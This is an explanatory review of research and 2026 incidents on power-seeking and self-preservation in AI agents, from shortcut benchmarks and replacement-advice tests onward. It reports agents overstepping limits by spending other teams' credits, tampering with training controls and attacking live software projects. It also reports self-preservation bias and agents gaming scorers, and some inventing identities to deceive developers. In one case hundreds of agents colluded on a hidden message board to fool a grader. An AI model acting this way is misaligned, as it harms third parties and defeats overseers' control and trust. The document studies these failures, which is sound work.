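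When the official route was open, as it was in most variants, models finished the job in 98.9% of valid runs, so all ten could do the work without a shortcut. The differences between them in those variants mostly reflect their tendency to take shortcuts rather than their ability. When the official route was blocked, a model had to find a way around the block, and only 12% of valid runs ended with the job done. A low rate of shortcuts there could reflect restraint or a failure to find the shortcut. GPT-5.5 was restrained in at least one case, since its report mentioned the transfer and explained that finance had to approve it.

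### Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The two Gemini models took the shortcut about equally often but on different tasks, according to the results on Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' project page. Gemini 3 Flash moved another team's credits in 17 of its 24 budget runs, more than half of all the cases in which it took the shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 of 24, and its other 21 cases were spread over five more tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accounted for all four runs in which a model submitted a job under an account it wasn't supposed to use, and five of the six in which a model interfered with the controls on a training run.

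With the budget job included, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash take shortcuts at the same rate. Without it, the rates would be 14.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The stronger model would then look much more prone to shortcuts, which would fit Bostrom's claim that more intelligent agents notice more of their instrumental reasons. Adding or dropping one job in a seven-job benchmark can therefore change whether shortcut-taking appears to increase with capability.

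The follow-up tested these two models on three jobs with the official route blocked and found a clearer difference between them. The researchers tried three measures: reminding the models of the policy, stating the specific limit in the prompt, and giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. Both models took the shortcut in most runs without these measures. Across the three measures combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in 2 of 27 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 10 of 27. Most of these cases came from the budget job, so the 54 runs aren't independent tests. Still, the stronger model seemed easier to restrain with plain instructions.

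### Recommending one's own replacement

Migliarini and colleagues tested a larger group of 23 models for inconsistent advice. In each of 1,000 invented scenarios, a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another whose average benchmark scores are up to 5 percentage points higher. The model under test advises on the decision twice, using the same numbers, first in the role of the current system and then in the role of the proposed replacement. The researchers count it as self-preservation bias if the model recommends keeping the current system in the first role and switching in the second.

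The measure doesn't depend on whether an upgrade is worthwhile, because a model scores 0% if it always rejects small improvements or always favors the better system. A model that answered at random would score 25%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. The bias was greatest when the replacement was only slightly better. In the role of the existing system, a model would cite integration costs and proven reliability, though the scenario mentioned neither, and it would dismiss the same costs in the role of the replacement.

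Migliarini and colleagues also list each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Across the 23 models, the correlation between this score and the bias is about −0.2, so differences in capability account for roughly 5% of the variation. This weak relationship depends on two of the least capable models, Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B, which have high rates of bias. Without them, the correlation is about +0.1.

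Such a weak correlation could result from a rate that rises with capability and then falls. Migliarini and colleagues found that some small models had low rates because they didn't grasp that "your model" referred to themselves. Storing Llama-3.1-8B's parameters at very low precision, which degrades a model, lowered its rate from 66% to 42%. The bias may therefore appear only in models able to understand the role and invent arguments for it, then decline in models able to notice that their arguments are inconsistent. But among models with GPQA scores above 80%, rates range from 3.5% to 77.7%, so something other than capability must matter a great deal.

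It's also unclear how much the test measures self-preservation. When the researchers asked the same models to compare the two systems as outsiders, their answers agreed more with the ones they gave as the newcomer than with the ones they gave as the incumbent. This suggests that most of the inconsistency comes from defending the system in use. However, a model might defend that system because the prompt assigns it to represent the system, rather than to preserve itself. A control in which the model represents someone else's software would separate the two explanations.

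Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate is hard to interpret because the model argued against its assigned system in both roles in about 24% of scenarios. In a separate test with real benchmark results, it accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including weaker ones. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it too deferential.

### Larger and smaller models from one family

Comparing models from one family removes many of the differences between developers. The table shows same-family pairs from Migliarini and colleagues' results. The last column shows which models in each pair reasoned before answering, because reasoning strongly affects the bias.

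| Family | Rate of bias, smaller model | Rate of bias, larger model | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 28.5% | Neither |
| Qwen3, 8 and 30 billion | 85.6% | 76.6% | Neither |
| Qwen3, 8 and 30 billion | 41.6% | 33.2% | Both |
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion | 54.8% | 51.5% | Both |
| Gemini 2.5, Flash-Lite and Flash | 42.1% | 26.7% | Neither |
| Claude 4.5, Haiku and Sonnet | 13.8% | 3.5% | Larger only |
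| GPT-5, Nano and Mini | 28.5% | 46.2% | Larger only |

In six of the seven pairs, the larger model is less biased, although two of the differences, in gpt-oss and in the Qwen3 models that reason, are small compared with the variation between runs. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so size may not explain their whole difference. Within families, greater size seems if anything to reduce this bias. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are less power-seeking, because the test penalizes inconsistency, and a larger model could become more consistent simply by comparing numbers more carefully.

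In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (January 2026), Jakub Hoscilowicz asked whether more capable models are harder to steer. He added short instructions to *InstrumentalEval*'s tasks and tested them on Qwen3 models. The 30-billion-parameter model without reasoning showed instrumental behavior in 81.7% of answers when the instruction encouraged it and 2.8% when the instruction discouraged it. With the discouraging instruction, larger models had slightly lower rates than smaller ones, both without reasoning (2.8% vs. 4.2%) and with it (4.2% vs. 9.9%). These percentages match 2, 3 and 7 answers out of 71, so the difference without reasoning may be a single answer. The instruction therefore had a very large effect, but the effect of model size is very uncertain.

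These results fit the difference between the two Gemini models and Højmark and colleagues' finding that more training made o3 more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. In each case, the more capable or further trained model was more responsive to guidance. Whether this makes a model safer depends on who provides the guidance, since the instruction that encouraged instrumental behavior was just as short as the one that discouraged it.

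### Capability, developer and training method

In *Instrumental Choices*, a model's developer predicts its rate far better than its capability does. The test includes two models each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the totals within each pair differ by at most two runs. The developer accounts for over 99% of the variation among these six models. Splitting six unrelated numbers into three pairs would account for 40% of their variation on average, so the pattern is strong, but it comes from a single developer whose two models both have high rates.

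In the self-preservation test, most developers' models do not have similar rates. Among the 19 models from the six developers with at least two models in the test, the developer accounts for about 43% of the variation in rates, compared with 28% expected by chance. Without the two Claude models, the figure falls to 10%, less than expected by chance. The rates of OpenAI's models range from 20% to 61%.

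The developers' order also changes between the two tests, so a developer's result on one is a poor guide to its result on the other. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models average 34% on the self-preservation test, slightly below the 38% average of OpenAI's five GPT-5 models. In *Instrumental Choices*, Google's average is 17% and OpenAI's is under 1%. The tests used different generations of models, so the developers may have changed their training in between. A model's readiness to spend another team's credits may also have little to do with whether it argues against its own replacement.

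Training method could explain differences both between developers' models and between models from the same developer, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The most direct comparison uses two versions of Qwen3-30B built from the same base model. Reinforcement learning taught one of them to reason at length, and its bias is 33%, compared with 77% for the other. He and co-authors expected the opposite, that reinforcement learning would increase instrumental behavior. But Qwen3-8B shows a nearly identical gap when users switch its reasoning on or off, with no change in training. So the reasoning may explain the whole difference, without any change in the model's goals.

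Successive models from OpenAI suggest that training matters in some other way. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 score 69%, 86% and 90% on the science questions, and their bias is 32%, 20% and 61%. A steadily increasing effect of capability cannot explain these results, because the bias fell between the first two models, when capability rose most. The bias then tripled while capability rose by less than 5 percentage points, which would look like a phase transition if only the last two models were plotted. A change in how OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 is a more plausible cause of the increase, and another such change could reverse it in the next release.

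## The same language model given more reasoning

Running a single model with different reasoning budgets keeps its training fixed, which avoids the uncertainty about what changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Raising the reasoning budget is a language model's closest equivalent to giving a planning program a larger search budget. One study of nine models found that longer reasoning consistently strengthened a stated wish to survive in only one. Another found that models' errors are less consistent when they reason for longer, but mainly when the models choose the length themselves.

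### Imposed budgets and natural lengths

A model that controls its own reasoning length usually reasons longer on harder questions. Suppose it spends 500 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% of them right, and spends 5,000 on each hard question and gets 50% right. Accuracy would then fall as reasoning length increased, even if the extra reasoning had raised accuracy on the hard questions from 40% to 50%. An experimenter can keep question difficulty from distorting the comparison by setting the budget and asking every question at both a small budget and a larger one.

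In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models at both imposed and natural reasoning lengths. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and three open models, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. To impose a length, they gave the Claude and open models a token budget and used the built-in low, medium and high settings on OpenAI's models. To study natural lengths, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so hard questions aren't overrepresented among the long answers.

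The two methods gave different results on 200 logic puzzles, in which a model must match people with their jobs and positions from a list of clues. When the models chose the length of their answers, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. When the researchers imposed larger budgets, four models tended to improve, and most of the others showed no clear trend. When they chose the length, the models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest answers, but in their longest they kept testing new hypotheses and questioning earlier deductions. A run that has gone wrong takes longer to finish, so the errors can cause the length instead of resulting from it. Ranking the answers to each question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for how well a particular run is going.

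Imposed budgets have a different weakness because the experimenter has to ask for them. Gema and colleagues told the models in capital letters to use all of their thinking tokens, and added a keyword such as "think harder" for larger budgets. The wording therefore changed along with the length, and the models followed the requested budgets only loosely. The researchers also tried a milder prompt that said the model didn't need to use the whole budget. On some tasks where long reasoning made Claude Opus 4 perform worse, the harm was smaller under the milder prompt, so part of it probably came from the pressure to use the whole budget.

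More reasoning also made some models rely more on bad assumptions. In one task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. With larger reasoning budgets, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. The problem disappeared when the prompt included a few example students with their grades. Similarly, some planning agents did worse with a longer horizon because their model of the world was wrong.

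A longer reasoning budget also doesn't have the same effects as a larger model, so trends across model sizes are a poor guide to what one model will do when it reasons for longer. Gema and colleagues gave three models nine tasks from an earlier competition that collected problems larger models get wrong more often. With more reasoning, the three models mostly performed the same or better.

### Stated wishes to survive

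Gema and colleagues also tested the nine models on questions about AI risk that people had written for Perez and co-authors' 2022 study. In one of the 953 questions on survival, developers tell the model that they have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it. The model has to choose whether it is okay with being unplugged. All of these tests used imposed budgets.

As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it was willing to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek R1. With 953 questions, sampling noise would typically move a rate near 50% by no more than about 3 points either way, so Sonnet 4's drop is too large to be noise. But Sonnet 4 was the only one of the nine models with a consistent drop, and Gema and colleagues focused on the survival questions because the trends there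 were clearest.

The questions about power and wealth are closer to resource acquisition, and answers to them changed even less with longer reasoning. On 998 questions about seeking power, eight of the nine models gave much the same answers at every reasoning length. On 985 questions about seeking wealth, seven showed no clear trend. On some questions about accepting changes to their objectives, several models gave fewer of the desired answers once they reasoned at all, but reasoning for longer made little further difference.

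The text of Sonnet 4's answers also changed. Without reasoning, it typically denied having any sense of self-preservation. With 1,024 reasoning tokens, it discussed in practical terms whether replacing a system made sense. With 16,384, it used more emotional language and described a reluctance to stop, though it often questioned whether the feeling was real or simulated.

Gema and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may reveal preferences that short answers conceal. It seems at least as plausible that a model required to write 16,000 tokens on how it feels about being shut down soon runs out of practical points and fills the rest with the kind of introspection common in human writing. Asking the same questions with the milder prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

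Sonnet 4's most common stated reason for preferring to continue was to go on helping people, which fits the instrumental convergence thesis and follows the same reasoning as Omohundro's chess robot example. If Bostrom is right that a more intelligent agent notices more of its instrumental reasons, we would expect Sonnet 4's shift when it reasons for longer. But we would also expect the same shift in the other eight models, which did not show it consistently. In Migliarini and colleagues' replacement test, reasoning roughly halved Qwen3-8B's bias.

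All of these are stated preferences, not actions. An experimenter could connect reasoning with power-seeking-like behavior by running tasks such as those in *Instrumental Choices* on one model at several reasoning budgets and recording forbidden shortcuts both per run and per action. Both measures are needed because a larger budget can also mean more actions, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Claw-Eval*. If every tool call carried a 0.5% chance of an unauthorized act, going from 6 calls to 12 would raise the chance of at least one such act per run from 3.0% to 5.8%, even though the chance per call stayed the same.

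### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about being disconnected, and it switched between accepting and objecting on almost every attempt. That suggests something closer to a coin toss than a stable preference. Either could produce an overall objection rate of about half, since Sonnet 4 might object half of the time to every question or every time to half of the questions. The example isn't typical, because the researchers picked this question for having some of the most variable answers.

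To measure the difference, Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behavior lies from the right answer, and variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. They then defined

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that its mistakes cancel out on average. The value for a set of tasks is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

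The formula is easiest to follow when each task has only two outcomes, pass or fail. If a model fails a task with probability p, its expected error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Hägele and colleagues score each unit test in coding tasks this way. The table applies the formula to five invented models, each attempting the same 100 tasks many times.

| Pattern of failure | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
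|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails 40 tasks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails 80 tasks half of the time | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Always fails 5 tasks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails 25 tasks a fifth of the time | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Fails all 100 tasks 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Suppose a developer improves a model from the second row to the fourth. Its systematic error falls from 0.20 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.20 to 0.04. Its error-incoherence still rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because systematic error falls by a larger factor than variance.

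For a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence is 1 − p, where p is the probability of failure, so any rare failure counts as highly incoherent, whatever causes it. This matters for power-seeking-like behavior, which most models in *Instrumental Choices* showed in only a few percent of runs.

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula that measures error with the KL divergence for multiple-choice questions, because these have more than two outcomes. A version that uses squared differences between probabilities gave similar results.

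### Longer runs and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions. They also gave the three commercial models the questions about AI risk, as well as 500 programming tasks that each required an agent to fix a real software bug. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where a model reasoned longer or took more actions. They call this their most robust finding.

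Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could reflect difficulty alone, since models reason longer on harder questions. They therefore compared repeated attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each science question at the median length, and those at each programming task at the median number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts.

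The first two rows of the table show how that can happen. Both models fail 40% of the time, but one always fails the same tasks and the other spreads its failures over twice as many tasks. Long attempts resemble the second model. They fail about as often as short attempts, but it is harder to predict which tasks they will fail.

Comparing attempts at the same question controls for much of the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Critics pointed out that a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two answers, whereas a long one can lead to any of them. The long attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built. Being undecided between two answers at the start might also make a model both reason for longer and choose almost at random.

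Imposed budgets are a better test of cause and effect, and they gave nearly the opposite result. When Hägele and colleagues raised the budget on the science questions, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that a long natural run mostly indicates that the model is struggling, and that a larger reasoning budget doesn't usually make a model's errors less consistent.

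Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help because they let a model notice and correct its own mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often the Qwen3 models used the word "Wait" in their reasoning, which may indicate that the model is reconsidering. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on one set of questions, and on the other, more frequent use of the word was associated with less consistent errors, so the explanation remains a guess.

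Averaging several answers had a much larger effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.20, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. The remaining error is mostly systematic. Averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, so the method works better for answering questions than for acting.

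### Larger models and an imitation optimizer

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

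The difference arose because bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Larger models were less likely to favor one wrong answer, but their answers still varied a good deal. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models gave broadly similar results, except that the Llama models did not become less consistent on the hardest general-knowledge questions. In the Qwen3 family, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

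Hägele and colleagues also tested, in an artificial setting, whether a network first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal reliably. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl by taking small steps downhill, and recorded 20,000 of its paths. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the program's next step. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Finally, they had each network generate 2,048 steps of its own from thousands of starting points.

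As the networks grew, the bias in where they ended up fell much faster than the variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it over a long sequence. But the training paths all led to the right place, so training never gave the networks a wrong goal to learn. A small network that consistently stalls halfway down the bowl has a large bias because it lacks ability, not because it has a different goal. The networks always took their most likely next step, so the variance in this test comes from different starting points, whereas in the language-model tests it comes from repeated attempts at one task.

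The paper's title comes from a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, published in 2023. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal could explain their behavior. Entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. The survey measured opinion, and its result may partly reflect that intelligent entities have more complicated goals. A thermostat, for example, looks very coherent by this standard because it does only one thing.

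### What error-incoherence leaves out

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics replied that this conclusion goes well beyond what the ratio measures.

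Their main complaint is that error-incoherence doesn't show the size of the systematic error. A powerful system with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias could score close to 1, and the score wouldn't show whether its remaining errors are dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would still be much better than one with a large bias, and that if it pursued a bad goal, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time.

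That answer is persuasive for harms that need many coordinated runs, such as a long campaign to gain control of a company's servers, but weaker for harms that need only one. A model that disables a safety control in 1% of its runs has an error-incoherence of 0.99 on that task, yet it would still disable the control about 100 times in 10,000 runs. If one of those runs gave it lasting access to something valuable, that access would remain even though the model left the control on in the other 9,900 runs.

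A model can also act purposefully within a run while varying between runs, and error-incoherence measures only the variation between runs. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro took another team's credits in 7 of 24 budget runs, which gives an error-incoherence of about 0.7 if we treat all 24 as attempts at one task. Yet in most of the benchmark's shortcut runs, the agent tried the official route first and then took a shortcut that helped it do its job.

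Some critics also considered the main finding trivial. They argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason for wrong goals to become more common there, so the share of random error has to rise. This doesn't follow for pass-or-fail tasks, where error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.5 if a model's failure rate rises from 20% to 50% on every task. On the programming tasks, both the error and error-incoherence rose as the number of actions grew, so failures must have become both more common and less predictable from one attempt to the next.

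A different objection is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to check for a danger it could easily have found, or weigh the danger and go ahead anyway. One critic proposed separating these by repeating the instruction just before the decision and by giving the agent a tool for requesting more information. Forgetting would explain why long runs are less consistent, since the instruction is easier to lose in more text. In the follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, reminding the models of the policy made shortcuts much rarer, which offers some indirect support for this explanation. However, a reminder may also work by signaling that somebody cares about the rule.

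Critics also doubted that the method could detect a scheming model that is still waiting for an opportunity to act. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that its designers don't want. This is true only if the tests include the situation in which it would act. In other tests, a careful schemer would make the same occasional mistakes as any other model and show the same error-incoherence.

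Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the original summary were sloppy, and the researchers revised it to specify that they measure the makeup of errors, not a model's overall coherence. He defended using such measurements to predict the ways much stronger systems will fail, arguing that trends in small models have often continued in large ones. But the models were tested on exam questions and bug fixes, where extra resources or staying in operation would help them little. How consistently a model fails at these tasks is weak evidence about what it would do when gaining access or avoiding a shutdown would help it succeed.

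### When the training objective is wrong

The results also depend on the training objective being close to what the designers want. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. In tasks where it isn't, they worry it would come to dominate the error, because greater capability shrinks the variance and the first gap but not the second.

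This could reverse the trend. Suppose, for example, that a flawed objective adds a fixed bias² of 0.04 and the first gap is zero. If variance falls from 0.20 to 0.01 as the model improves, total error falls from 0.24 to 0.05, and error-incoherence falls from 0.83 to 0.20. The better model fails less often, but most of its remaining error comes from repeating the same mistake. The larger traffic networks that parked on the ramp failed in this way, because their reward favored parking.

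Højmark and colleagues' promise test on o3 gives a rough idea of the same effect in a language model, if we treat its runs as repeated attempts at one task. When the model believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, training made the failure more frequent and more consistent, with error-incoherence falling from 0.60 to 0.13. The same stretch of training made the failure less frequent and less consistent when the model believed its grader rewarded honesty, and error-incoherence rose from 0.76 to 0.91.

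## What agents did in security tests and on live systems in 2026

In most of the experiments described so far, models had short tasks and little use for extra access. In 2026, developers and evaluators had agents work on difficult hacking problems for hours or days, and some agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Reports of this work show instrumental behavior on a larger scale than any laboratory benchmark has, but few of them compare models under equal conditions.

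### Successive OpenAI models in one simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran three OpenAI models through the same simulated security test, with no live systems within reach. AISI tested the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's results. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra completed one on software outside its assignment in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers.

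Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, which would mean 14 attacks against 3. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But zero attacks in 48 runs for GPT-5.5 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the three figures don't establish whether the behavior grew steadily or jumped with Astra.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The attack rate might have been much lower if a person had answered "no". When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

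Part of the rise probably reflects greater ability. In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and its successor in all 12, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The successor was also faster, with a median run of 15.4 hours against Astra's 42.6, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If Sol and Astra started unrequested attacks equally often, Astra would produce the whole gap just by finishing 4.6 times as many of them. However, AISI found that Astra also engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally, so a higher completion rate may not be the full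 explanation.

Other measures of misconduct did not rise. AISI had earlier counted how often five models cheated on hacking tasks with clear rules and a defined path to the solution. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

OpenAI's own tests even suggest the opposite. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its models on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 higher-severity flags and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. Monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, but OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions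 overall.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating on hacking tasks | 14.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% | – |
| Runs with a completed, unrequested attack in simulation | – | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Higher-severity flags on simulated coding tasks | – | – | 73 | 34 |
| Completed runs that solved AISI's hardest network | – | – | 0% | 100% |

These results are compatible if Astra breaks rules less often in ordinary work but can carry out much more elaborate violations when a hard task leads to them. They could also arise if Astra behaves better when it detects a test. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its attack figures. The figures could be too low if a model holds back when it detects signs of monitoring, or too high if it goes ahead because nobody in a simulation can get hurt.

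### Nineteen actions on the open internet

AISI ran that simulation because, in late July 2026, agents in one of its evaluations had taken similar actions against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

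In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment itself.

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent, and each later run offered an opportunity that the earlier ones had lacked.

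The open internet and disabled filters made the behavior possible, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it unsurprising under those conditions. But they don't explain why it was concentrated in one model, since the five models other than Mythos 5 and Sol took no such action in their 44 runs. The instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems as off limits, as OpenAI points out, but AISI had not explicitly prohibited using the internet for other purposes or deceiving people.

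AISI attributes the actions to the agent's persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could only succeed by going out of scope. Similarly, *Instrumental Choices* found that shortcuts were rare in everyday office jobs but more common when the official route was blocked. The agent sometimes went out of scope even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt isn't the whole cause.

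### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

The largest incident began in OpenAI's own tests. On July 7, the company started launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, or "flag", as proof. Six days later, hundreds of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the attack happened.

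ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal system and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

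Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read ExploitGym's paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so instead of submitting the flag and stopping, they spent the next days looking for ways to fool it. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day it gained access to private files. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, roughly 700 agents in all. Their reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope.

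The models were the same before and after this jump, which looks like a phase transition when plotted against time. One agent's discovery gave all the others a new opportunity, and they took it within hours. An abrupt rise in misconduct among deployed agents therefore doesn't imply an abrupt change in the underlying model.

### Access as a means to the task

Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack's main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Greenblatt's (2026) post on the same investigation lists less common reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. This focus on the scorer resembles the growing sensitivity to graders that Højmark and colleagues measured during o3's training.

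Two details support the view that agents wanted access because it would help with the task. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating research sent others to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets. They found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterward. Another agent prepared an experiment that might have revealed more about the scorer. It estimated that the experiment had a more than 10% chance of spoiling the agent's own result and a less than 5% chance of helping, and removed it before submitting.

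Agents also gathered access before they had settled on exactly how to use it. They were pursuing three plans at once: replacing the target software, altering the logs and tampering with the scoring. Better internet access and control of the shared system would have helped with all three. This resembles the convergence Bostrom described, since agents with different tasks and plans sought the same resources. But they were all trying to pass the same benchmark, so the incident is not evidence of convergence across a wide range of final goals.

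The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as a way of completing their own tasks. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs so that others could observe the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it expected to fail anyway. Many did, because they had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. Recruiters approached agents with little budget left and told them they had no score to lose. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help "peers", and an OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. So the access served the agents' tasks, but some of the coordination was probably a learned habit. These experiments showed no sign that agents valued their own continuation for its own sake.

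Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the transcript check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had on the first night. They sought resources they had no use for because they were wrong about how they would be scored, much like the planner that fetches a harmful tool because its model of the world is wrong.

### The number of agents as a search budget

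Gao and colleagues treated the number of answers sampled from a model as a kind of search budget. The number of agents can serve as a similar budget. Suppose each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of finding an unauthorized route. The table shows how many agents we would expect to gain access if each keeps its discovery to itself, and how many if the first to find the route tells the rest.

| Agents | Chance that at least one finds the route | Expected number with access, no sharing | Expected number with access, sharing |
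|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 700 | 50% | 0.7 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 70% | 1.2 | 840 |

When agents share what they find, going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the number with access by almost 100, compared with 10 when they don't share. This is because a larger group is more likely to make the discovery and has more agents to share it with. A message board can therefore make a rare event nearly universal without changing what a single agent can do or tends to do.

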